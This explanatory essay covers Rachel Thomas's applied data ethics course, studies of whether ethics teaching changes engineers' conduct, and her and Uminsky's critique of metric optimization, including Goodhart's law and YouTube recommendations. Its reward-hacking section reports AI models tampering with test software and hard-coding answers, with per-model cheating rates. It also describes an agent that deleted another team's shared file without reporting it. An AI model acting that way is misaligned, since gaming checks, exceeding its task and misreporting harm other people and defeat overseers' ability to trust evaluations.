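# Rachel Thomas's data ethics program and her critique of metric optimization

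## The data ethics course and the San Francisco center

Rachel Thomas is a mathematician and data scientist who works on the harm that data systems do to people now. She co-founded fast.ai, an organization that teaches machine learning for free, and in 2019 the University of San Francisco (USF) made her the first director of its new Center for Applied Data Ethics. Her teaching on data ethics covers the misuse of data and of the software that runs on it, including biased predictions, surveillance, disinformation, and decisions that nobody is accountable for. In a 2022 article in the journal Patterns, she and the mathematician David Uminsky argued that AI is prone to one particular failure because it optimizes numbers that only stand in for what people want. She had already been teaching a version of that argument for two years.

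Thomas earned a PhD in mathematics from Duke University in 2010 and worked as a data scientist and software engineer. In 2016 she and Jeremy Howard started fast.ai. Thomas (2026), in *My friends all hate AI; I just joined an AI startup*, recalled that they admired neural networks but disliked where the big AI companies were taking the technology. A small, homogeneous group was making decisions for everyone else, and they hoped to reduce its control by teaching people with unlikely backgrounds to build the technology themselves.

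The center opened in August 2019 inside USF's Data Institute, with its first year funded by Craig Newmark Philanthropies, the craigslist founder's organization. Thomas (2019) announced it in *USF Launches New Center of Applied Data Ethics*, noting that companies were already selling police facial recognition products that made far more errors on Black women. She planned a public seminar series, a three-day workshop on technology policy, an evening course and research fellowships. She declined to write a set of AI ethics principles because she thought there were already plenty. USF also required every student in its data science master's program to take a data ethics course.

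In *Introducing the first cohort of USF CADE Data Ethics Research Fellows*, Thomas (2020) presented the center's first three research fellows: Ali Alkhatib, who trained in computer science and anthropology; the political philosopher Razvan Amironesei; and the bioethicist Nana Young. Rumman Chowdhury, who had led the consulting firm Accenture's work on responsible AI, held a separate fellowship in ethical entrepreneurship, according to the Center for Applied Data Ethics. Alkhatib later became director. The center became the Center for AI and Data Ethics in 2023 and, in *Who We Are*, attributed the new name to the growing prominence of AI.

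The center's current director, Robert Clements, is a statistician who joined the University of San Francisco in 2022 from the health technology company Optum. Its affiliated faculty now include a law professor and a theologian, and much of its visible work is with outside partners. In one project the university describes, two students wrote software for the American Civil Liberties Union of Northern California that matches police body-camera video to written reports. The ACLU needed it for a class action over racial profiling of drivers, which involved more footage than anyone could watch.

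### Six lessons, cases first

Thomas first taught the course in January and February 2020, on weekday evenings, to working professionals from a range of backgrounds. That spring she taught a version online to the master's students, with short weekly assignments and a final exam. In August 2020 she put the lectures and readings on the web for anyone to use, with no prerequisites. The *Syllabus* has six lessons:

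1. Disinformation, including deepfakes, false claims about the coronavirus and foreign influence operations.
2. Bias and fairness, including the many competing definitions of "fair".
3. Ethical foundations and practical tools.
4. Privacy and surveillance, with cases such as phone apps that track their owners and facial recognition in schools.
5. "Our ecosystem": metrics, the design of platforms, and venture capital's appetite for very fast growth.
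6. Algorithmic colonialism, which is Thomas's heading for companies that extract data and profit from countries they know little about, and next steps for students.

Thomas's course covers two current problems before turning to ethical foundations in Lesson 3, although most ethics courses for engineers could be expected to start with foundations. Thomas (2020), in *Applied Data Ethics, a new free course*, explained that the two problems should provide context and motivation. The fast.ai deep learning textbook, which has its own chapter on *Data Ethics*, follows the same order. Its readers train working models in the first part and learn how those models work afterwards. Disinformation, one of the two problems, suits this approach because design choices, bad actors, human psychology and money all contribute to it. A student who has spent an evening on it has a concrete case for testing an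 ethical theory. Thomas did assign some theory before Lesson 3, as a short text called "What is ethics?" was required reading for the first week.

The course relies on cases, so their accuracy matters. The reading lists for the master's version and the free public version both include an article by Guillaume Chaslot, a former YouTube engineer and a critic of the site's recommendation system. In *Ethics in Data Science MSDS course*, the list for the master's version, Thomas added that Rebecca Lewis's work offered a counter view on what recommendation systems do, and listed a study by Lewis as optional reading. The free public version does not list Lewis's work.

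Thomas drew practical tools from the Markkula Center for Applied Ethics at Santa Clara University, where the philosopher Shannon Vallor had published seven exercises for engineering teams in 2018. In *Ethical Toolkit*, Vallor blames much of the harm that technology companies do on teams whose members think alike or share blind spots because they have lived similar lives. Her exercise "expanding the ethical circle" addresses this by having teams meet to discuss set questions about whose interests they have assumed without asking, who will be affected without using the product, and who might use it that they did not expect.

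Vallor applies the exercise to an invented company designing an app to help young people with autism in social situations. The team members all think the aim is noble, but none of them is autistic. As they go through the questions, they realize they have never asked autistic people whether they want such an app. They also notice that people with general social anxiety are likely to use the app, and that some professionals may worry it will replace other support. So they invite young autism activists and care workers to talk. The designers learn that some of their ideas came from films, that users would face privacy and safety risks the team had not considered, and that many autistic people reject the language of treatment and would prefer other people to become more accommodating. The team finds enough common ground to go ahead with a changed design, and keeps the same people involved through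 testing and marketing.

This is a good exercise and takes little effort, but Vallor wrote the example to go well. A harder case is a team that learns in week ten that its product should not ship in week twelve. Vallor recognized this difficulty and warned in the same toolkit that a company gets whatever behavior its incentives reward.

### Metrics, proxies and Goodhart's law

Lesson 5 covers incentives, and Thomas assigned her own essay "The Problem with Metrics" for it. A metric is a number that people use to judge or steer a system, such as watch time, a test score or an error rate. Many metrics are proxies, measurable stand-ins for a goal that is hard or impossible to measure. Thomas's 2026 essay gives an example: a school that shows children AI-generated passages and then quizzes them with AI-generated multiple-choice questions. Ideally, the children would get absorbed in real novels,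 but absorption is hard to measure, so the school counts right answers.

Suppose the school's engineers train a machine learning model, a program that works out its own rules from examples, to pick each child's next passage. They have to give it a cost function, the number that training reduces, and they choose the share of quiz questions that children get wrong. Training adjusts the model's internal settings many thousands of times to lower this share, which is the model's only link to the goal. If passages that are too easy to fail lower the share, the model will tend to pick them, and scores will improve without the children reading any better. Raising a metric without advancing the goal it stands for is called gaming.

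Goodhart's law is the general observation that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. It comes from British monetary policy in the early 1970s, when Bank of England officials hoped to control monetary growth using statistical estimates of how the stock of money moved with interest rates and incomes. The relationship broke down after a 1971 reform of bank lending because banks and borrowers behaved differently under the new rules, and money grew much faster than the equations predicted. Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank, remarked in 1975, partly as a joke, that any statistical regularity tends to collapse once the authorities use it for control. The familiar wording about measures and targets came later. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern used it in 1997, writing about the auditing of British universities. In their Patterns article, Thomas and Uminsky argue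 that AI makes this problem worse.

### Does ethics teaching change conduct?

Thomas lists four learning outcomes for the course. Students should understand the impacts of data misuse, be able to investigate how algorithms shape their lives, be able to analyze new products for risks, and leave with a toolkit of practices for their workplaces. Only the last directly concerns what students do after the course. Fiesler, Garrett and Beard (2020) reviewed more than 100 syllabi for *What Do We Teach When We Teach Tech Ethics?* and found huge variation in topics but more agreement on aims. Courses commonly aimed to teach students to critique, spot issues and make arguments, but a student who learns these skills may still release a product despite its problems.

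There seems to be no published evaluation of Thomas's course, so the evidence has to come from other programs. One of the better-studied programs is at the University of Toronto, where computer scientists and philosophers teach short ethics modules within ordinary computing courses. Diane Horton and colleagues evaluated two of these modules in 2022. According to *Notes on: 'Embedding Ethics in Computer Science Courses'*, a reader's summary of the paper, 842 students took part, of whom 217 took the modules and the rest formed a control group. Students' interest in ethics and their confidence that they could deal with ethical issues both rose. However, students were not randomly assigned, the two groups differed demographically, and the results were based on students' ratings of themselves.

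*Publications and Presentations*, from the Embedded Ethics Education Initiative, summarizes the Toronto team's later research. In 2023 the researchers concluded that more modules are not necessarily better. The gains also faded between semesters, but a further module brought scores back to their earlier level. In 2024 the team asked students who had been on work placements whether the modules had helped them there, and cautiously reported that they can. The Schwartz Reisman Institute published some of the students' comments in *Embedded Ethics Education Initiative*, including one from an intern who had added accessibility features that no one had asked for. This is evidence of behavior at work, but it is an anecdote that the program chose to publish.

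Smaller studies have found larger effects. In *Ethics Training Agents* (2026), fifteen groups discussed the ethics of design decisions in a role-play that included AI agents. On questionnaires before and after, awareness of ethical issues rose with an effect size (Cohen's d) of 1.43 and reasoning about consequences with one of 1.28, where 0.8 is conventionally considered large. I would expect much of this increase from any session in which people discuss ethics before answering questions about it.

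All of these studies measure attitudes. Abdalla, Abdalla and colleagues (2026) point out in *Cost-of-Ethics Crisis* that most evaluators rely on proxies such as students' own reports of satisfaction and awareness. Their review of the field is also the source for the fading scores at Toronto. They looked at job applications instead, surveying 129 computer science students and recent graduates in Canada and the United States, all from schools that taught some AI ethics. They asked respondents first which companies they had applied to, then what they objected to (military work, for example, or invasion of privacy), and then how they explained any conflict between the two answers. Most ranked pay, location and workplace culture above ethical and social issues. Many said that they needed the money or that no employer was clean, and one would "take an internship from Satan if it means I don't go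 homeless". The sample is small and has no comparison group of students without ethics teaching, so it cannot show that the teaching had no effect. It does show that students from schools that teach AI ethics may still apply to companies whose work they object to.

*Biased Programmers?* (Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues, 2020) has the strongest design, a randomized experiment that examined the output of the participants' code. About 400 machine learning engineers, most of them from a university bootcamp, each built a model to predict people's math scores from the biographical details on a job application. One group received sound training data. The other three received data from a skewed sample of people. Of these, one got no help, one got a plain reminder that algorithms can be biased, and one got the reminder plus a jargon-free paper on how to correct for skewed samples. The researchers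 then ran each model on 20,000 new people whose real scores they knew.

Better data reduced bias the most. The reminder made predictions more accurate, mainly by making them less erratic, but had little effect on bias. Engineers who understood the technical paper did reduce bias, but most did not follow its advice, and their models were worse than those of engineers who had received only the reminder. A reminder is much less instruction than six evenings of Thomas's teaching, so the result does not carry over directly. It is still the closest thing there is to a test of whether telling engineers about bias changes what they build, and it suggests that telling them does little to reduce bias unless they can apply a correction method.

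The experiment also bears on Thomas's hope that a more diverse profession would do less harm. Cowgill and colleagues found no sign that women or minority engineers wrote less biased code, but men's errors tended to resemble other men's, so averaging a man's and a woman's predictions improved accuracy. These results support mixed teams more strongly than they support expecting any individual to do better.

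For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023) interviewed 25 people, 21 of whom worked in or close to ethics at technology companies. Their colleagues were mostly friendly to them, but product managers controlled time and budgets, launch dates came first, and staff earned promotion by improving the company's "North Star" metrics, the few numbers that guide the whole firm. One former intern at a company that depended on user engagement had to prove that leaving a harmful feature alone would lose the company more money than slowing it down. He never saw evidence that concrete. When others offered engineers a tool for checking fairness, the engineers asked whether the threshold was 80% or 85%. One interviewee had learned to avoid the words "fairness" and "ethics" and talk about product quality instead.

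These accounts come from one side, and many people the researchers approached declined to talk, often because of confidentiality agreements. Still, they fit the case Thomas made for the policy workshop when she launched the center: "Individual behavior change will not address the structural misalignment of incentives." The evidence suggests that a course like hers can give people the words and confidence to raise a problem, but that any action depends mostly on who has the authority to delay a launch.

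### Present harms and long-term risks

Thomas left AI in 2023, worn out by years of opposing companies with far more money and reach, and took a master's degree in microbiology and immunology. In August 2026 she announced that she was returning to AI. She had joined Answer.AI, the company that fast.ai had grown into, to work on AI in education and on SolveIt, a tool that lets users edit the AI's responses and decide each next step themselves. She wrote that AI ethics is still often "treated as a marketing exercise" or focused on theoretical questions rather than actual human suffering.

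The interviews with ethics staff give some support to the first charge. The second is vaguer, because Thomas does not say which theoretical questions she means. She may mean the puzzles of academic philosophy, since Lesson 3 includes an essay called "Enough With the Trolley Problem". But other critics make the same complaint about work on the risk that advanced AI escapes human control or kills everyone. The journal Nature ran an editorial in 2023 telling people to stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today. *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* (Loi, Müller and Spielkamp, 2025), a position paper from the advocacy group AlgorithmWatch, is milder. It argues that long-term risks deserve to be taken seriously, but that talk of superintelligence gets in the way of governing AI well.

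People who work on the longer-term risks reply that the size of the possible loss matters as well as its likelihood, so extinction can be worth preventing even if it is improbable. *Big bang, low bar*, an essay answering the Nature editorial, takes its title from this principle. In one survey, the median machine learning researcher put a 5 percent chance on human-level AI leading to an outcome that bad. They add that nobody has to choose between the two kinds of risk. In a 2023 statement, leading AI scientists and company heads called extinction risk a global priority alongside other risks to society. To someone who lost benefits because of a faulty program, this may sound like a promise of attention later, and the reply leaves open how to divide a fixed budget. But it shifts the dispute to the factual question of whether attention to one kind of risk comes at the expense of the other.

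Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this on public opinion. They registered their hypotheses in advance and ran three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Each participant saw five news items about AI as a threat to humanity, five about its present harms, five about its benefits, or none. The items about the threat to humanity made people rate AI as more capable of causing catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. Concern about present harms stayed high, and participants in every group thought those harms more likely than catastrophe.

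The paper's title slightly overstates its findings. In the second experiment, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a result that just missed statistical significance after correction for the number of tests (p = 0.051). The third and largest experiment found no such drop, so the effect is most likely small or absent. A larger limitation is that Hoes and Gilardi measured public opinion right after people read a few headlines. Thomas's complaint is about what a profession works on, and research money, jobs and legislators' time could shift from present harms to extinction risk without any change in public worry.

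People on the long-term side also have a practical reason to care about present harms. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who want more public pressure for AI governance, argue that warnings of extinction have not produced lasting mobilization. They say people become more concerned when the subject is jobs, relationships and mental health.

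## The argument that optimizing metrics goes wrong

The essay that Thomas assigned for the lesson on metrics began as a blog post in September 2019, *The problem with metrics is a big problem for AI* (Thomas, 2019). The post collected cases in which people pursued a metric and lost sight of its purpose. By February 2020, she and Uminsky had turned it into a preprint, *Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI* (Thomas and Uminsky, 2020). The preprint kept most of her cases, connected them to earlier research on Goodhart's law, and developed her closing advice into three remedies. The final article, published under the same title in the journal Patterns in May 2022 (Thomas and Uminsky, 2022), added a fourth remedy, external audits.

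The argument has five premises:

1. Most current AI works by optimizing a metric.
2. Any metric is only a proxy for what people really care about.
3. People can game metrics, and will.
4. Metrics tend to give too much weight to the short term.
5. Many online metrics record what people do in environments built to be addictive.

The conclusion is that optimizing metrics gives results far from optimal, but the strength of this claim varies. It is unqualified in the preprint's introduction, but by the last page it covers only "solely optimizing metrics". The summary of the 2022 article makes a still milder claim, that the "unthinking pursuit of metric optimization can lead to real-world harms". Hardly anyone would dispute this version, since one bad case is enough to prove it. The unqualified version would be much more useful to an engineer deciding whether to optimize something, but it needs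 more support than the five premises give it.

### What training optimizes

Thomas and Uminsky support the first premise by citing a textbook that defines training a neural network as reducing a cost function. They conclude that deep learning is by definition "a process in which a measure is the target". The same is true of nearly all machine learning.

Their argument takes an odd route, though. They start from the mathematical definition of a metric as a distance. A distance d(p, q) between two points is never negative, is zero only when the points are the same, and is the same in both directions. It also obeys the triangle inequality, d(p, r) ≤ d(p, q) + d(q, r), so a detour is never shorter than the direct route. They then move to cost functions and business targets such as page views, and describe the mathematical and business meanings of "metric" as closely linked.

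A cost function need not be a distance. If the designers of a medical model set a penalty of 10 for missing a real stroke and 1 for a false alarm, the "distance" between stroke and no stroke is 10 in one direction and 1 in the other. Squared error, one of the most common cost functions, breaks the triangle inequality because the squared error between 0 and 2 is 4, while those between 0 and 1 and between 1 and 2 add up to only 2. Page views are a distance only in the trivial sense that every count is some distance from zero.

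None of this weakens the argument. It assumes only that training optimizes a number and that the number stands in for something else, so it doesn't need the mathematical definition.

The gap between the cost function and the business target matters more. Suppose a video site trains a model to predict how long each viewer will watch each video. The cost function is the prediction error, so lowering it only makes the predictions more accurate. The site then uses the predictions to show each viewer the videos that will keep them watching longest. Only this second step optimizes watch time, and the site could have used the same model for something else, such as suggesting a good point to stop. So the definition of deep learning does not by itself show that Goodhart's law applies to the business target, because that depends on how the site uses the predictions.

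### A proxy that passes every test

A 2017 study by the economist Sendhil Mullainathan and the physician Ziad Obermeyer best illustrates the second premise. They looked at which items in a patient's electronic record best predicted a future stroke. Several of the strongest predictors, including accidental injury, a benign breast lump and a colonoscopy, made no medical sense. Thomas and Uminsky explain that the data showed who had gone to a doctor, received the right tests and ended up with a billing code for stroke, rather than who had actually had a stroke. Getting that code depends on insurance, time off work, childcare and whether doctors take the symptoms seriously. The model had largely learned to pick out people who use a lot of health care.

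Engineers routinely test a model on data held back from training, but that test would not have caught this problem. It detects overfitting, which is when a model memorizes quirks of its training examples and so does well on them but badly on new ones. The stroke model would do well on both, because the held-back records contain the same billing codes, and people who use a lot of health care are more likely to have the stroke code there too. Finding the problem would require measuring strokes another way, for example by scanning the brains of a random sample of people, whether or not they had ever seen a doctor.

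"Any metric" is still too strong. In the board game Go, players want to win, and the result records exactly whether they did. Thomas and Uminsky use "any" in their list of principles but "typically" in their discussion. The argument holds with the weaker word, because most of what people want from medicine, schools or news can't be measured as exactly as a win in Go.

### Gaming, short horizons and junk food

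Thomas and Uminsky draw their examples of gaming mainly from hospitals, teachers, essay-grading software and YouTube. They also cite older examples from research on Soviet production targets. Factory directors took care to beat the plan by 5 percent but never by 25, output clustered at the target, and managers neglected whatever the plan did not measure.

Their main example of short-termism is the American bank Wells Fargo. The bank measured long-term customer relationships by cross-selling, which means selling more products to existing customers. It put its staff under intense pressure to raise the number, and they opened 3.5 million deposit and credit card accounts without the customers' consent.

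The case is real and damning, but it is at least as good an example of gaming as of short-termism, and it doesn't involve AI. A better reason to believe the premise is that long-term metrics are slow to collect. A bank that wants to know how many customers stay for ten years has to wait ten years to find out, and managers want numbers this quarter.

Unlike the others, the fifth premise concerns the setting in which companies collect the data. The evidence is a 2019 study of about 11,000 shopping websites by Arunesh Mathur and colleagues. They found 1,818 "dark patterns", designs that trick or pressure users, on 11.1 percent of the sites (1,254). More popular sites were more likely to have them. This is solid evidence of manipulation, but a shop that misleads buyers is not necessarily addictive, and the premise is mostly about clicks and viewing time on social platforms.

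Thomas and Uminsky illustrate the worry with a comparison from the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci, who likens recommendation systems to a school cafeteria on autopilot. It detects that children like sugar, fat and salt, and loads the next plate as soon as they finish the last one. As the children get used to the food, the cafeteria serves more extreme versions. Counting empty plates would accurately show that the food is popular, but not what the children would choose in a better cafeteria, however many plates were counted. Thomas and Uminsky accept that this is true of today's online platforms, not of metrics in general.

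### When a higher score means a worse result

Suppose all five premises are true. It still does not follow that optimizing a metric does harm, because an imperfect proxy can be a good guide. Whether it is depends on how the proxy and the goal come apart. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, distinguished four ways:

- Regressional: the metric is the goal plus some error, so choosing the highest scores also means choosing lucky errors. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of drafting basketball players on height alone.
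- Extremal: the metric tracks the goal in the ordinary range, but pushing it far beyond that range leads to conditions where it no longer does. A wind gauge may read too low once the wind is stronger than its makers designed it for.
- Causal: someone acts on the metric, or on something connected to it, and breaks its link with the goal. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) describes how this could happen in AI training. If informative answers tend to be long, a model that grades answers may learn to reward length, and selecting for its approval then produces longer answers that are no better.
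- Adversarial: other people with aims of their own respond to the metric, as the Wells Fargo staff did.

The regressional variant is easy to work through with numbers. Let each item's score be its true value plus a measurement error. The two are independent, and both follow a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. True value and error then contribute equally to the spread of the scores, so on average half of any score is true value and half is luck. In symbols:

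expected true value = score × 1 / (1 + 1)

An item that scores 2 has an expected value of 1, and one that scores 4 has an expected value of 2. The scores are twice the expected values, but a higher score still means a better item on average. Anyone who knows the size of the error can correct for it by halving the scores, which is why *Embedded Agency* treats this as apparently the easiest variant to beat. If this were the only form of Goodhart's law, the unqualified conclusion that optimizing metrics goes wrong would be false, because optimizing harder would keep helping, though by less than the scores indicated.

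This result depends on the bell curve. Suppose one record in a thousand also has a typing error that adds 100 to the score. An item that scores 100 almost certainly has the typing error, and its expected true value is 0, the same as for an item picked at random. An item that scores 2 still has an expected true value of 1. So even simple error can mislead badly if it is occasionally enormous. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) proved more generally that optimizing too hard can be merely useless or actually harmful, depending on how often the gap between the measure and the goal takes extreme values.

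If the errors are well-behaved, the conclusion that optimizing metrics goes wrong holds without qualification only when one of the other three variants applies. An invented delivery company illustrates the extremal variant. In its records, faster drivers deliver more parcels safely. Those who make 12 drops an hour get 11 parcels to their owners, and those who make 20 get 18 to theirs. The company trains a scheduling program to maximize drops per hour, and the program reaches 30. At that speed drivers have no time to wait for an answer at the door, so they leave parcels on doorsteps, and thieves take half of them. Compared with drivers who make 20 drops an hour, the metric has risen by 50 percent, but safe deliveries have fallen from 18 an hour to 15. No driver cheated, and the company's original finding was correct for the speeds it had data on.

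This is also the best support for the claim that AI makes things worse. A human manager might have pushed drivers from 20 drops to 22 and never found out at what point the metric stops tracking the goal. Manheim and Garrabrant argue more generally that Goodhart effects matter more as people put more power into optimizing the proxy.

Thomas and Uminsky summarize the four variants but do not sort their own cases by them. Doing so would have been useful, because the cases call for different responses. The stroke model looks regressional, since the billing code reflects both strokes and something else, but its error depends on insurance and access to doctors rather than chance. The model will therefore tend to overlook the same kinds of people, and halving everyone's score would not help them.

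### When proxies hold up

Thomas and Uminsky call gaming "almost inevitable", particularly when a metric has too much power. A later paper, *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails* (John, Caldwell and colleagues, 2024), is more careful about the conditions. It compares cases of "proxy failure" from economics, neuroscience, ecology and AI, and opens with Hanoi in 1902, where French officials paid a bounty for dead rats and later for rat tails alone. Residents handed in thousands of tails, but tailless rats began to appear in the streets, and some people bred rats for the money. When the officials ended the program, the breeders released their rats, and the city had more rats than ever.

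John and colleagues argue that a pressure toward failure arises under two conditions. First, the proxy affects whoever produces it, through rewards or selection. Second, the system is complex enough that the proxy can rise without serving the goal. The Hanoi and Wells Fargo cases both met these conditions. Nobody has to intend harm or even know about the proxy. In one of their examples, addictive drugs raise dopamine, which the brain uses as a rough signal of value, without providing anything of value.

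But proxies under pressure don't always fail. Some are very hard to fake because a good result requires the quality being measured, as when a person shows strength by lifting 100 kilograms in front of judges. Others stay informative even when they are inflated. If every teacher raises every grade by the same amount, the grades still show who did better. Competition can also push companies to correct bad proxies, since a company that rewards the wrong behavior may lose customers to one that does not. By this account, proxy failure lasts longest in institutions that face little competition.

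I would not rely heavily on competition, since Wells Fargo had plenty of competitors and its staff still opened millions of accounts. John and colleagues also admit that their hypothesis that complexity makes failure more likely still needs rigorous testing. Even so, their version of the third premise is better than "can, and will", because an engineer can use it to look for high stakes and easy ways to raise the number without doing the work.

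### Reward hacking in 2026

In the cases so far, people chose the metric or responded to it. AI systems can also find loopholes in a metric themselves, which is called reward hacking. Thomas and Uminsky mention a copy of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, that learned to pass forever when the rules allowed it. They include reward hacking in their broad subject but mostly set it aside, because the term usually refers to an algorithm's internal behavior and they were interested in people and algorithms acting together.

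That was a reasonable division in 2020, when most of the well-known examples came from games and simulations. Even in 2022, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* left adversarial effects out of its experiments because the models were not capable enough to manipulate the proxy on purpose. Current models are much more capable. Developers train them partly by reinforcement learning, in which a score rewards the model's successful attempts. The difference between the cost function and the target largely disappears here, because training pushes the model's own actions toward the score. NIST, the US standards agency, warns that developers have to design these training tasks carefully or models will settle on unintended solutions that earn a high reward.

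The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) notes that others had already documented models attacking the software that tests them, searching online for existing solutions, and writing known answers straight into their code. The institute calls such behavior cheating but does not assume any intent to deceive. In *最新安全评估报告*, the Chinese technology writer 茄子 (2026) gave the institute's figures for five models on cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview tried to cheat in 7.8 percent of runs, the lowest share, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 in 14.1 percent (67 of 475).

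The widest comparison comes from the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public tracker that the security startup Gray Swan launched in December 2026. Its reward hacking test covers 20 models and reports the share of runs in which an agent, an AI system that carries out tasks on its own, cheated on ordinary work. Faisal (2026) wrote in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that the test used 25 scenarios in 11 software environments, with five repeats of each variant. The table combines the tracker's figures with others from the same test that the Ukrainian news site InternetUA (2026) reported in *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти*.

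| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

"Cheating" here covers tampering with the scoring, reaching the goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and ignoring a limit the agent should have respected. In one run that Faisal describes, a user asked an agent to free up space in a storage area shared by several teams. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it. The deletion improved the number the user cared about but harmed the other team. This is close to the mix of people and algorithms that Thomas and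 Uminsky wanted to study, so their reason for setting reward hacking aside is weaker than it was.

The results support the first two premises, that AI optimizes a measure and that the measure differs from the goal. They also extend the third, because here the system games the measure without a person doing so. Gray Swan's cheating test does not examine short-term metrics or addictive environments.

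They also count against the idea that gaming is inevitable, at least at a fixed rate. Two models from the same company differ by more than 50 percentage points, and the best model cheated in fewer than one run in a hundred, so how developers build and train these systems makes a large difference. But now that the cheating rate is public, it is itself a metric that developers have a reason to improve. Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that they stay out of training data, but a developer could still train a model on similar tasks and reduce its measured cheating rate by more than its cheating in real work.

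## What later evidence says about the main cases

Thomas and Uminsky draw their principles from real cases and call them "well supported". They rely mainly on four: YouTube's recommendations, the firing of a teacher in Washington, waiting-time targets in English hospitals, and software that grades essays. Researchers have since learned the most about YouTube, and their results count against the most serious charge.

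### Watch time and the Russia Today video

In 2012 Google wrote on its blog that longer viewing was a sign that people were happier with what they found on YouTube. Guillaume Chaslot, the former YouTube engineer on Thomas's reading lists, worked on the recommendation system. He told Columbia Journalism Review that "total watch time was what we went for" and that YouTube rejected all his ideas for recommending better videos. Chaslot argues that this target favored conspiracy theories, because viewers who come to believe the rest of the media is lying will watch more YouTube. His account is good evidence of what YouTube was optimizing, but his work on the system could not show him what the same people would have watched without it.

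Chaslot is also the source for the main example of gaming on YouTube. His monitoring project, AlgoTransparency, collected 84,695 videos in one week of April 2019, just after the Mueller report on Russian interference in the 2016 US election was released. He counted how many channels YouTube had recommended each video from, and one video about the report, from the Russian state broadcaster Russia Today, was far ahead of the rest. In a statement quoted in Daring Fireball's *YouTube Gamed Into Recommending Russian Propaganda on Mueller Report* (2019), Chaslot said YouTube had recommended it more than half a million times, from more than 236 of the just over 1,000 channels he monitored. The Mac Observer's *YouTube Recommended Russian Site to Analyze Mueller Report* gave a lower count of over 400,000 and noted that YouTube said it could not reproduce the data.

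Thomas wrote in 2019 that the chart "strongly suggests" Russia Today had gamed the algorithm. The 2020 preprint is more careful and attributes the suspicion to Chaslot. The caution was justified because the outlier had more than one possible cause. Russia Today may have used fake accounts, or the algorithm may have matched a new video on the week's biggest story to many other videos about it. Only YouTube had the account records that could settle the question. The video drew only about 55,000 views, roughly one for every seven recommendations even on the lower count, so a high number of recommendations did not mean a large audience.

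### Do recommendations radicalize viewers?

Thomas and Uminsky cite a 2019 study by Manoel Horta Ribeiro and colleagues for the more serious claim, that recommendations help to radicalize people. According to the summary in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025), Ribeiro's team traced nearly 6 million commenters across 349 channels and found that people who commented on moderately extreme channels were more likely to comment later on "alt-right" ones. The team also found that YouTube's recommendations led from moderately extreme channels to alt-right ones, but found none that led there directly from mainstream media. These data cannot show whether the algorithm moved the commenters toward alt-right channels or whether they would have gone there without it.

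*Examining the consumption of radical content on YouTube* (Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues, 2020) looked at what people viewed on YouTube and elsewhere on the web. It found no evidence that recommendations systematically caused far-right viewing, which seemed to reflect tastes that people also showed on other sites. But browsing records contain only what people clicked on, not what YouTube offered them.

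The same group addressed this with bots in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues, 2023). They took the viewing histories of 125 real people, deliberately including many heavy viewers of far-right videos. For each person, four bots watched the same 60 videos, so that YouTube had the same information about all four bots. One bot then watched the next 60 videos the person had actually watched. The other three followed YouTube's suggestions, taking the top sidebar video, a random sidebar video or a random homepage video.

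The bots that followed the suggestions ended up with less partisan videos than the bot that copied the person. The gap was small for centrist viewers and largest for the heaviest viewers of far-right content. In a second experiment, bots with a far-right viewing history switched to moderate videos. Far-right videos largely disappeared from their sidebars after 30 to 40 videos, but a few remained on their homepages after 90.

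This is the best evidence on what the recommender adds to people's own choices, but it has two important gaps. The histories date from 2021 and 2022, after YouTube changed its algorithm in 2019 and said this had cut viewing of "borderline" content and harmful misinformation by 50 to 70 percent. Thomas and Uminsky relied on evidence from before or around that change, and nobody can now rerun the old system. The experiment also treats whatever people watched as their preference, but earlier recommendations may have helped form it.

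Haroon, Wojcieszak and colleagues (2023) used 100,000 automated viewers to test YouTube's recommendations in *Auditing YouTube’s recommendation system for ideologically congenial, extreme, and problematic recommendations*. Each viewer watched 100 videos from one part of the political spectrum and then followed the recommendations, which became only slightly more extreme. Channels that the researchers classed as problematic, such as those promoting QAnon or other conspiracy theories, never made up more than 2.5 percent of recommendations, but 36.1 percent of the automated viewers encountered at least one.

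Liu and colleagues ran four experiments with 8,883 participants to test whether the videos change people's minds. In the first three, participants used a copy of YouTube to watch a video about gun control or the minimum wage, then chose up to four more, each time from four recommendations. For some participants, three of the four recommendations took the same side as the last video, while for the others the recommendations were evenly split.

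The slanted recommendations changed what people watched but barely changed their opinions. Conservatives who received them chose a share of liberal videos 12 percentage points lower than conservatives with balanced recommendations, about what random picking would have produced. On a policy scale from 0 to 1, the only significant effects were a shift of 0.03 among conservatives and one of 0.05 among moderates who started with a conservative video, both in the same study. In the fourth experiment, some people saw steadily more extreme videos, again with no substantial effect on attitudes.

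These results make it hard to argue that YouTube's current algorithm radicalizes viewers in large numbers. They don't rule out slower effects, since the average session lasted 23 minutes and people use YouTube for years. They also don't rule out a strong effect on a small number of vulnerable people.

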